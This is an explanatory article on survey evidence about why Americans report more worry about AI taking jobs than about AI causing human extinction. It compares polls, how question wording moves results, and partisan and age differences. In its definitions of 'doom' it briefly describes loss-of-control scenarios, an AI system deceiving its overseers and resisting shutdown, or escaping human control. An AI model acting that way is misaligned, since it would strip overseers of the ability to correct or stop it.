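# Why people worry more about AI taking jobs than about extinction, and whether fear of death explains it

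## What is being compared, and how do surveys measure it?

Polling firms ask the public about many possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI), including job loss and the far greater harm of human extinction. Surveys have often found more worry about job loss, although the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the pollster asks the question. One proposed explanation is that people push away the thought of extinction as they do the thought of their own death. Both the gap and this explanation are open to doubt, and much of the doubt arises because surveys measure several different things under the name of worry.

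YouGov began asking Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% that year to 17% in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). The subject became news in the spring of 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. The organisation's web page for the *Statement on AI Risk* says that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe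 risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion of them. Wide public alarm came only in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning and pollsters put new questions to the public. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the warning drew over 100 million views within days.

### The two harms

"AI job loss" can mean that respondents lose their own jobs, that someone in their household does, or that the whole economy has fewer jobs. The answers differ a lot. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone they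 live with out of work. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked that same month whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, 71% said fewer.

So the share more than doubles when the question moves from people's own jobs to the national economy. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who commented on the March results for Quinnipiac University Poll, thought people were more willing to predict a tougher labour market than to picture themselves losing out in it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of research from several countries, describes a similar pattern: a minority fear for their own jobs, while people generally expect AI to raise unemployment. Some of the jump comes from question wording, because Pew asked what people expect and the other two asked what worries them. Someone who expects fewer jobs in 2046 but plans to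 have retired by then would count in the 71% without necessarily being worried.

Even questions about one's own job are hard to compare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29% of all adults surveyed in February and March worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI, close to Quinnipiac's 30%. However, 30% of Annenberg's respondents were not working. Among those who were, about 41% were worried, well above Quinnipiac's figure from almost the same weeks. Perhaps people find a cut in hours easier to imagine than an obsolete job. The two organisations also reached people differently, one by telephone and the other online.

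AI extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would be worse than anything in history, but it would not be extinction, because hundreds of millions of people would survive and might rebuild. Public discussion tends to use words like "doom" for both, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. These include human misuse, such as a group using AI to design a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system deceives its overseers and resists being shut down.

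Misuse and loss of control are ways for harm to come about, whereas extinction is an outcome. Either could lead to extinction or stop far short of it. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Christiano expected that people who built it without better alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to, would "permanently lose control of it", and added that in that case "most people could die". This is a prediction of loss of control and a possible catastrophe, though many readers will have taken it for a prediction of extinction.

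Survey questions also fail to separate these risks clearly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026; a March survey has the same title) has an item on whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is close to extinction but doesn't name it. The same survey made people choose between AI that humans use to harm humanity and autonomous AI agents that harm humanity. More people chose the human users, but neither option mentions extinction, so the result doesn't show how they rank it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but a respondent could reasonably take "harm" to mean anything from a bad medical decision to extinction.

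The most detailed list of AI worries has a subtler form of the problem. *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.) describes a study from October 2025 in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI. Job elimination ranked fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, but extinction was not on the list. Half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of superintelligence, as AI that might shape civilisation in ways "potentially" harmful to humanity. The possible end of all life on Earth came up only in the last sentence of a longer description, which the other half also read.

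### Five measures that people confuse

Concern is how worried respondents say they are about an outcome that a survey names. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Most headlines about AI and extinction are based on this type of question. People can answer "very concerned" because they think extinction may well happen, or because it would be terrible even though they think it very unlikely, and the pollster counts both answers the same way.

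Perceived likelihood is how probable a respondent thinks an outcome is, regardless of how much it worries them. A survey would typically ask, *How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years?* Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about both 10 and 50 years in April 2023. The period matters because a risk can seem negligible over a decade but serious over a lifetime. Perceived likelihood and concern do not always rise together. In a second poll that April, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction. It found that 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. Presumably some people who expect an act of God do not fear it.

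Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. A survey question about severity might be, "If AI killed every human being, how bad would that be compared with AI putting half of all workers out of a job?" Pollsters seem to ask such questions much less often, perhaps because they think they know the answer.

A forced-choice question asks respondents to pick between harms, as in *Which worries you more, AI taking jobs or AI ending humanity?* It shows which harm worries each person more, but not by how much. Someone very worried about both harms can give the same answer as someone barely worried about either, so if 70% choose jobs, it does not follow that 70% are unworried about extinction.

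Issue priority is how people rank a subject against other public problems, such as prices, health care and immigration. Surveys can measure it by asking *Which two issues matter most to you?* Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which 27% of American voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 6% is weak evidence of the indifference described in the headline, because a voter can be seriously worried about many issues but choose only two. It also doesn't compare the two harms well, because it covers AI as a whole, and a voter who fears for jobs may well have chosen the economy instead.

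A hypothetical example shows how much the five can differ. A pollster asks Ruth, a payroll clerk, about three harms: scams that use AI, job losses across the economy, and extinction.

| Measure | AI scams | AI job losses | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Somewhat concerned | Very concerned | Not very concerned |
| Perceived likelihood | 95% | 80% | 2% |
| Severity if it happens | Bad | Very bad | The worst thing possible |
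| Forced choice | Second | First | Last |
| Issue priority, out of 20 problems | 12th | 4th | 20th |

In Ruth's answers, extinction comes first on severity and last on everything else. These answers are consistent, but one newspaper could truthfully report that she considers extinction the worst thing AI could do, and another that it is the AI harm she worries about least.

### Why the ranking looks puzzling

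Extinction would kill everyone and end every job, along with the income, social standing and family life that unemployment harms. It therefore seems odd to worry more about losing jobs than about extinction, which includes that loss.

It is unsurprising that people rate job loss as more likely than extinction. If AI killed everyone, nobody would have a job, so job loss must be at least as likely over the same period. Ruth's estimates of 80% for job loss and 2% for extinction therefore could not logically be reversed. It is equally unsurprising that people rate extinction as more severe. The rankings that need explaining are those on concern, forced choice and issue priority, where the greater likelihood of job loss and the greater severity of extinction push answers in opposite directions.

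A crude model shows how hard they pull. Suppose that a person's concern $C$ about a harm equals its probability $p$ times its severity $s$. Ruth will then be more concerned about jobs than about extinction only if

$$0.80 \times s_{\text{jobs}} > 0.02 \times s_{\text{extinction}},$$

which means that extinction must be less than 40 times as bad as the job losses. For the death of about eight billion people that looks far too low, and few would defend it if someone put it to them. But the result depends heavily on the 2%. If Ruth thought the chance of extinction was one in a million, extinction could be up to 800,000 times as bad as the job losses and she could still sensibly worry more about jobs. Anyone who finds the public's ranking irrational therefore needs to know what probability the public has in mind.

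People also don't seem to decide how much to worry by multiplying probability by severity. Early in its second April 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about particular causes, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Nuclear war is only one way humanity could end, so if concern followed probability and severity, it could not be higher for nuclear war than for extinction from any cause. YouGov attributed the higher figure to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, and they can picture losing a job very easily.

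There are five main candidates for explaining why extinction might rank below jobs:

- People may think extinction very unlikely, as Ruth does.
- They may take it seriously but not feel its scale, since concern tends to grow far less than the number of people affected, a tendency that psychologists call scope insensitivity.
- Extinction may be too unfamiliar and distant to compete with layoffs, much as Jain argued that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters who do not see the effects in their own lives.
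- People may avoid thinking about extinction because it makes them think about death, an idea that draws on terror management theory, according to which people control their fear of death by defending their worldview and self-esteem.
- Or they may see nothing that they could do about it, which was the complaint of Forlini (2026), a technology reporter, about Coxon's warning.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a single survey answer will rarely separate them. For example, people might tell a pollster that extinction will never happen because they think it is unlikely, as the first explanation holds, or because they are pushing the thought of it away.

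## Do people worry more about losing jobs to AI than about extinction?

Americans worry more about AI taking jobs across the economy than about AI ending the human race, but they seem to worry slightly less about AI taking their own job than about extinction. Both findings come from one poll, which is the best for this comparison because respondents answered almost identically worded questions about each harm in the same interview.

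YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults online between 31 March and 2 April and found more concern about AI replacing jobs than about it causing human extinction, 76% to 45%. One question asked each respondent how concerned they were about ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from fifteen. For "the replacement of human jobs", 45% were very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned. A later question asked about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

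YouGov also asked employed respondents how concerned they were about losing their job, or some of their hours or salary, because of AI. Only 14% were very concerned and 22% somewhat concerned. The total of 36% is nine points below the figure for extinction. The two figures cover different groups, since fewer than half of the sample had jobs, and workers may be less concerned about extinction than retired people or students are. But workers would have to be far less concerned about extinction than everyone else for jobs to regain a lead close to 31 points.

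The question about people's own jobs is the right one for testing whether they care more about their livelihoods than their lives, and its results leave little to explain. But people also worry more about the labour market than about the survival of the species, and that 31-point gap needs an explanation. People tend to see AI as a bigger problem for society than for themselves. In the October 2025 study of 403 Americans, Travis M. found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

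Job losses ranked eleventh of the fifteen items on YouGov's list by the share of people who were very concerned, well behind misleading deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) at 63%. More people were also very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" (57%), a mild form of losing control of AI, than about job losses. So people do worry about losing control of AI, but they are less concerned when asked about the worst that could follow.

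Worry about jobs was also far more common in a much larger survey. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that personally concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale, where Anthropic counted two or more as worry. Job loss came first at 64%, ahead of people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

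The sample is too large for chance to explain a gap of 37 points, but the choice of item and the procedure might explain some of it. The destruction of civilisation could leave survivors, so it isn't quite extinction. Terrorism was a separate item, so someone who expected terrorists to end humanity with AI's help would also have had little reason to flag the rogue AI. Flagging an item probably also takes more concern than a direct question does, since someone mildly concerned about extinction will say so when asked directly but may well pass over it in a list of twenty. In YouGov's own poll four months later, which used direct questions, concern was 12 points higher for jobs and 18 points higher for the end of the human race.

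In the study by Travis M., jobs ranked fourth out of 16 concerns, "ceding of more and more control to AIs" seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. Here too, the milder form of losing control ranked above the extreme one. The ranks exaggerate the differences, though. Travis M. warns that many neighbouring items are statistically hard to separate, and participants were on average more than "somewhat concerned" about every item, including superintelligence, except the possible suffering of AI systems.

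In the same study, people who worried more about any one of 16 AI harms tended to worry more about the others too. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. These results give little support to the idea that one group of people fears for jobs and a separate group fears superintelligence.

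In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July 2026 survey, 58% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. Neither of the center's two survey waves that year included a question about extinction, so the results can't be used to compare the two worries.

### What people expect to happen

Large majorities expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on interviews with 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May, reports that 79% think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. The Pew Research Center's figure from late June is lower, at 71%, even though it covers the next 20 years. Part of the reason may be that Pew let people answer "not sure", and 14% did (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Of those who gave an opinion, about 83%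 expected fewer jobs. In YouGov's April poll, 64% expected fewer jobs and 18% were unsure, which makes 78% of those with an opinion.

The closest equivalent for extinction is a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, that Jain presented for *The Argument*. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 44 points below Pew's 71% for jobs. Jobs were bound to lead on this measure, so only the size of the gap is informative. The 27% may be the more surprising number. If more than a quarter of voters really think AI is likely to kill everyone, those voters can't be calm because they think extinction is unlikely.

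A poll for *Politico* seems to show far more people taking the possibility of extinction seriously. Public First, a London-based pollster, asked 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk were more than double the share of voters who thought extinction likely in June.

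Some of that difference may reflect alarm over Coxon's warning, but people could have given both sets of answers without changing their minds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten should call it unlikely, but can reasonably call it a significant risk. Even a chance of one in fifty might count as a moderate risk when the outcome is the end of humanity. "Likely" ordinarily means a probability of more than half, whereas "risk" covers both how probable an outcome is and how bad it would be. The June question is therefore the better one to compare with forecasts about jobs.

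### Before and after the September alarm

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction worry, based on its question about the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults, and YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more results.

| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
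| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of roughly four points, so the difference between 43% and 46% may be due to chance. The fall to 36% and the later recovery look too large for that. Concern was growing again by the middle of 2025, and by April 2026, five months before the alarm, it had returned to its starting level. Android Central also reports that most Americans in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, almost a year before Coxon resigned, thought AI might one day destroy humanity.

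It is harder to tell how much the alarm added, because most of the autumn polls used new questions. In a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI might threaten human survival. That total of 73% isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 45% from April because of differences in wording, discussed below.

The best evidence of a rise comes from comparing concern about the same subject over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% were by September 2026. Concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The figure for all adults was still 45% in April 2026, so much of the liberals' rise probably came after that, unless moderates had become much less concerned in the meantime. This timing is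 consistent with the alarm having caused the rise, but events earlier in the summer could also have caused it.

At the same time, people's overall view of AI barely changed. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. If the alarm did raise concern about human survival, it didn't make people more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives.

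Worry about jobs had also been growing, even before the September news. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points in Pew's polls between 2024 and June 2026, and by six points in a year in Gallup's. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) compares Quinnipiac's results from April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who feared that their own jobs would become obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. YouGov found no such rise in workers' concern about losing their jobs or hours. About 35% were concerned in July 2023 and June 2025, and about 36% in April 2026. Perhaps workers feared a pay cut from the start, but have become more likely to think of their own jobs as "obsolete" as AI has improved.

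In early October, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran the poll that came closest to asking about both harms after the alarm. It asked Americans how important various aims were for the government's handling of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. But the question was about what government should do, and people who favour human control may have been thinking of harms much milder than extinction.

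The same person can worry about both job losses and extinction. One respondent, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, named the loss of jobs as his first concern, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. A poll that recorded only his biggest worry would have listed jobs and left out the rest.

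### Top issues and biggest worries

Few voters consider AI a top issue, even among those who think it likely to end humanity. In *The Argument*'s poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high.

Since 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% did so without choosing AI as a top issue, only about 2% both thought it likely and chose AI. That is about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, about one in eighteen chose AI, or roughly 4% of the whole electorate. Voters who believed that AI would probably kill everyone were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue. Because the figures are rounded, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, but even at 3%, eight in nine of these voters would have worried more about something else.

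That result is stranger than a low overall ranking. Either many of the 27% did not mean "likely" very seriously, or they meant it and saw no reason to treat AI as a political issue. The result also doesn't show how job loss would rank, since a voter who chose AI may have been thinking of jobs. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters. The interviews ended three months before the September alarm, so they can't show whether it had that effect.

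Asking people to choose between job loss and extinction would settle which worries each of them more, but the forced choices that pollsters have offered compare other harms. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. The poll also covered data centres and their effect on energy bills, which would have made respondents think about electricity. Job loss looks like the public's main worry about AI when polls leave out electricity costs, so the result mostly shows that the ranking depends on the options offered.

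When Quinnipiac asked people in September which of two sources of harm concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. People may rank a rogue AI low partly because they think other people are the greater danger. This would also help explain Anthropic's result, in which respondents flagged criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI going rogue.

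Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked people to describe in their own words how they expected AI to change things over the next five years, so their answers weren't limited to a list of options. Job loss and economic displacement was the dominant theme "by a wide margin". This is good evidence that jobs come to mind first. But the five-year limit makes people more likely to mention jobs than extinction, because someone who expects extinction in 2050 has no reason to mention it.

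### How wording moves the numbers

People may interpret "how concerned are you about the possibility" in two ways. They may report how much the outcome worries them, given how likely they think it is, or they may assume the outcome happens and report how bad it would be. Ruth, the payroll clerk, put the chance of extinction at 2% but thought it the worst thing possible. She would answer "not very concerned" on the first reading and "very concerned" on the second. She thought job losses were 80% likely and very bad, so her answer about them would be the same on either reading.

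The ambiguity should therefore raise the figures for extinction more than those for job losses. If some of YouGov's 45% meant only that the end of the human race would be terrible, the real gap is wider than 31 points. Extinction's nine-point lead over people's own jobs is also less secure than it looks, because losing a job is a more likely and smaller harm, so the second reading would inflate the figure for jobs less.

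Quinnipiac's wording probably raised its figure further. Roser (2026) reproduces the full question in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. It was about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could" and "potentially" both make it easier to express concern, and humanity could survive such a threat. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. Someone could be concerned about the first possibility but not the second. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero.

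Undecided people also account for part of the difference between the two polls. In YouGov's April poll, 18% were not sure how concerned they were about extinction, compared with 8% for jobs being replaced. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%. This reduces the difference between the polls from 28 points to 20, and the rest has to come from the wording, the events of those months and the way each organisation reached people. Leaving out the undecided also narrows YouGov's gap between jobs and extinction from 31 points to about 29.

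Naming AI seems to matter less. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. AI is a technology, so concern about it shouldn't be higher, but the four-point difference is within the margin of error. The similar results suggest that many people already think of AI when a pollster mentions a technology that could end humanity.

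Offering a middle answer can shift a result by much more. When Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and 39% said it does more harm. When Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life, most people chose either more good or more harm, and 55% expected more harm. Roser compared five American surveys of this sort and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, though the size of the difference varied.

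Wording can shift answers to questions about jobs just as easily. In August 2025, Lange and Alper reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". "Too many" implies that the loss would be bad, and "permanently" rules out finding another job. In June 2026, Reuters/Ipsos asked about people's own households without using either phrase, and 53% were worried. Depending on which questions are compared, worry about jobs can far exceed worry about extinction or fall below it.

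Roser left out every poll that used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, citing as a reason one such poll in which a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew repeated the question with a panel it had recruited at random, and only 3% agreed. YouGov's panel, which Anthropic's survey also used, is opt-in. People who click carelessly add more to a rare answer than to a common one, so opt-in polls may overstate extreme concern about extinction. The same people also answered the question about jobs, so the gap between the two harms should be less distorted than either figure. Opt-in panels can't be the full explanation, though, because Quinnipiac telephoned random numbers and got the highest figure of all.

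### Who worries more

Democrats worry more than Republicans about both harms. Reuters reported that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in the June Reuters/Ipsos poll feared for a job in their household. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The divide on extinction is recent, since conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which may have kept his supporters' concern from rising as liberals' did.

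Democrats and Republicans appear to differ more in how much they worry than in how they rank the harms. Job loss was the top fear for both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) in Anthropic's survey. It was also the top fear in every state, from Iowa at 71% to Mississippi at 57%.

The evidence on age is less clear. In 2026, 73% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% said so. But CBS News (2026), using a YouGov survey from 13 to 15 May, found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. The results may conflict because the surveys used different panels and wording. In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that young adults worried more than older adults about AI replacing jobs they depend on.

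Much of the age difference in worry about one's own job comes from retirement. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried about their job or hours, compared with only 8% of those aged 65 and over, most of whom were not working. Among people with jobs, the figures come to about 48% and 30%. The figure for those under 30 is about 33%, lower than their pessimism about the job market would suggest. *Politico* reported only that concern about the destruction of humanity crossed age groups, and gave no similar breakdown.

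Higher earners are more optimistic about AI but no less concerned. In YouGov's April poll, 44% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 24% of those with less than $50,000. Yet 51% of the richer group said they were concerned about advances in AI, as did 45% of the poorer group. In Anthropic's data, more educated people were also more concerned, with postgraduate degree holders nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people who had not gone beyond high school. Reuters, however, found that people's worry about jobs in their own household differed little by education.

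Contact with AI may reduce worry about job loss but increase worry about extinction. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never used it. MarketingProfs reports that 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of everyone surveyed. But knowing about AI is different from using it, and Travis M. found no link between how much people said they knew and their overall concern about AI. In that study, a dozen traits including age, income and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

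All of these polls are American. GovAI's overview found a similar split in other countries between people's views of their own jobs and of the wider economy. In Britain, the share of people who picked robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction more than tripled between 2016 and 2023. Neither result compares worry about job loss with worry about extinction, so the American gap may not hold elsewhere.

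### Which harm leads on each measure

Job loss ranks above extinction on five of the ten measures below, and extinction ranks higher on two. But several of the comparisons use a substitute for extinction or combine two separate polls.

| Measure | Which harm leads | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern, with jobs across the economy | Jobs | 31 points (76% to 45%) | YouGov, one poll, April 2026 |
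| Concern, with the respondent's own job | Extinction | 9 points (45% to 36%) | YouGov, same poll, but only workers answered about jobs |
| Worry, from a list of 20 harms | Jobs | 37 points (64% to 27%) | Anthropic and The Decoder; the rival harm is a rogue AI destroying civilisation |
| Average concern, from a list of 16 | Jobs | Nine places (4th to 13th) | Travis M.; the rival harm is superintelligence |
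| Concern, with a job in the household | Extinction | 20 points (73% to 53%) | Quinnipiac University Poll in September and Reuters in June; the September question was about a threat to human survival |
| Perceived likelihood | Jobs | 44 points (71% to 27%) | McClain and Park and Jain, separate polls |
| Changes expected in five years, in people's own words | Jobs | A wide margin | Change Research |
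| Importance for government | Neither | About eight in ten for each | Fortune; the rival aim is keeping AI under human control |
| Forced choice | Unknown | No direct contest | RealClearPolling and Quinnipiac University Poll pair other harms |
| Issue priority | Unknown | 6% chose AI as a whole | Jain |

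## Do people think extinction unlikely, or not especially bad?

People think AI is far less likely to end humanity than to cost jobs, which partly explains why extinction ranks lower among their worries. This probably isn't the full explanation, because in two recent surveys the median American gave extinction from any cause a 5% chance within about a century, which is high for an outcome that kills everyone. The other simple explanation, that people don't find extinction especially bad, has less support. About two-thirds call it bad, and even people who see nothing uniquely bad about it would still be weighing eight billion deaths against unemployment.

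### How likely people think it is

Few surveys ask the same people how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much it would matter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked both in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They wanted to test the common complaint that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the harms AI already does. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data.

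Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

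In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. They came to suspect that this question, their measure of "capability", mixed up likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the June experiment they used all three questions. People rated existential risks well below immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about equal to them on impact.

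The likelihood scores fit the first explanation, although the ten-year limit will have lowered them for anyone who expects a catastrophe later. The impact scores are harder to believe, because taken literally they mean that people think an AI catastrophe would matter about as much as biased decisions or misinformation. But people gave AI's benefits about the same score too, so they were evidently not rating how bad each outcome would be. A ten-point scale also can't represent an outcome thousands of times worse than the others. Hoes and Gilardi's existential category covers AI escaping human control with catastrophic results, which need not include extinction.

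The headlines about catastrophe had these effects:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
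| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

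The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had had no effect, three or four of those tests would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. After adjustment, only the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm held up in a second experiment, and only on the five-point scale. The same people's ratings on the ten-point scale shifted about half as much, relative to the length of the scale. The one hint of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, just missed the threshold, and in the larger June experiment there was a small change in the opposite direction.

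Even the effect that held up was small, about a sixteenth of the scale in June. People who had just read five headlines about catastrophe still rated immediate harms highest. So people don't rate existential risk low merely because they haven't heard about it, though reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than the weeks of news that followed Coxon's resignation.

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, another study from the same period, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano report that most Americans disagree with "p(doom) sentiments". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, so the study seems to show that the public rejects the idea of an AI catastrophe altogether. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, gives two of the statements they used, "I worry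 that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

Despite the name, both statements measure concern rather than probability, and an AI that took over the world might leave people alive. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed their 402 participants in June 2023, so the data are also older than Hedrih's headline suggests. Two months earlier, YouGov had found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, so an unworried majority is about what one would expect. Guingrich and Graziano's more useful result is that lonelier and more neurotic people took a darker view of AI's large-scale impact, which suggests that answers about worry depend partly on temperament and not just on how likely people think a disaster is.

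Few people put AI near the top when they compare it with other threats to humanity. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

But respondents had only three choices, so AI's share depends on what else they fear. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats (18% to 12%), but 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Someone who thought AI quite likely to cause extinction, but nuclear war, climate change and pandemics even more likely, would not be among the 16% who chose AI, while someone who thought all four risks negligible might be.

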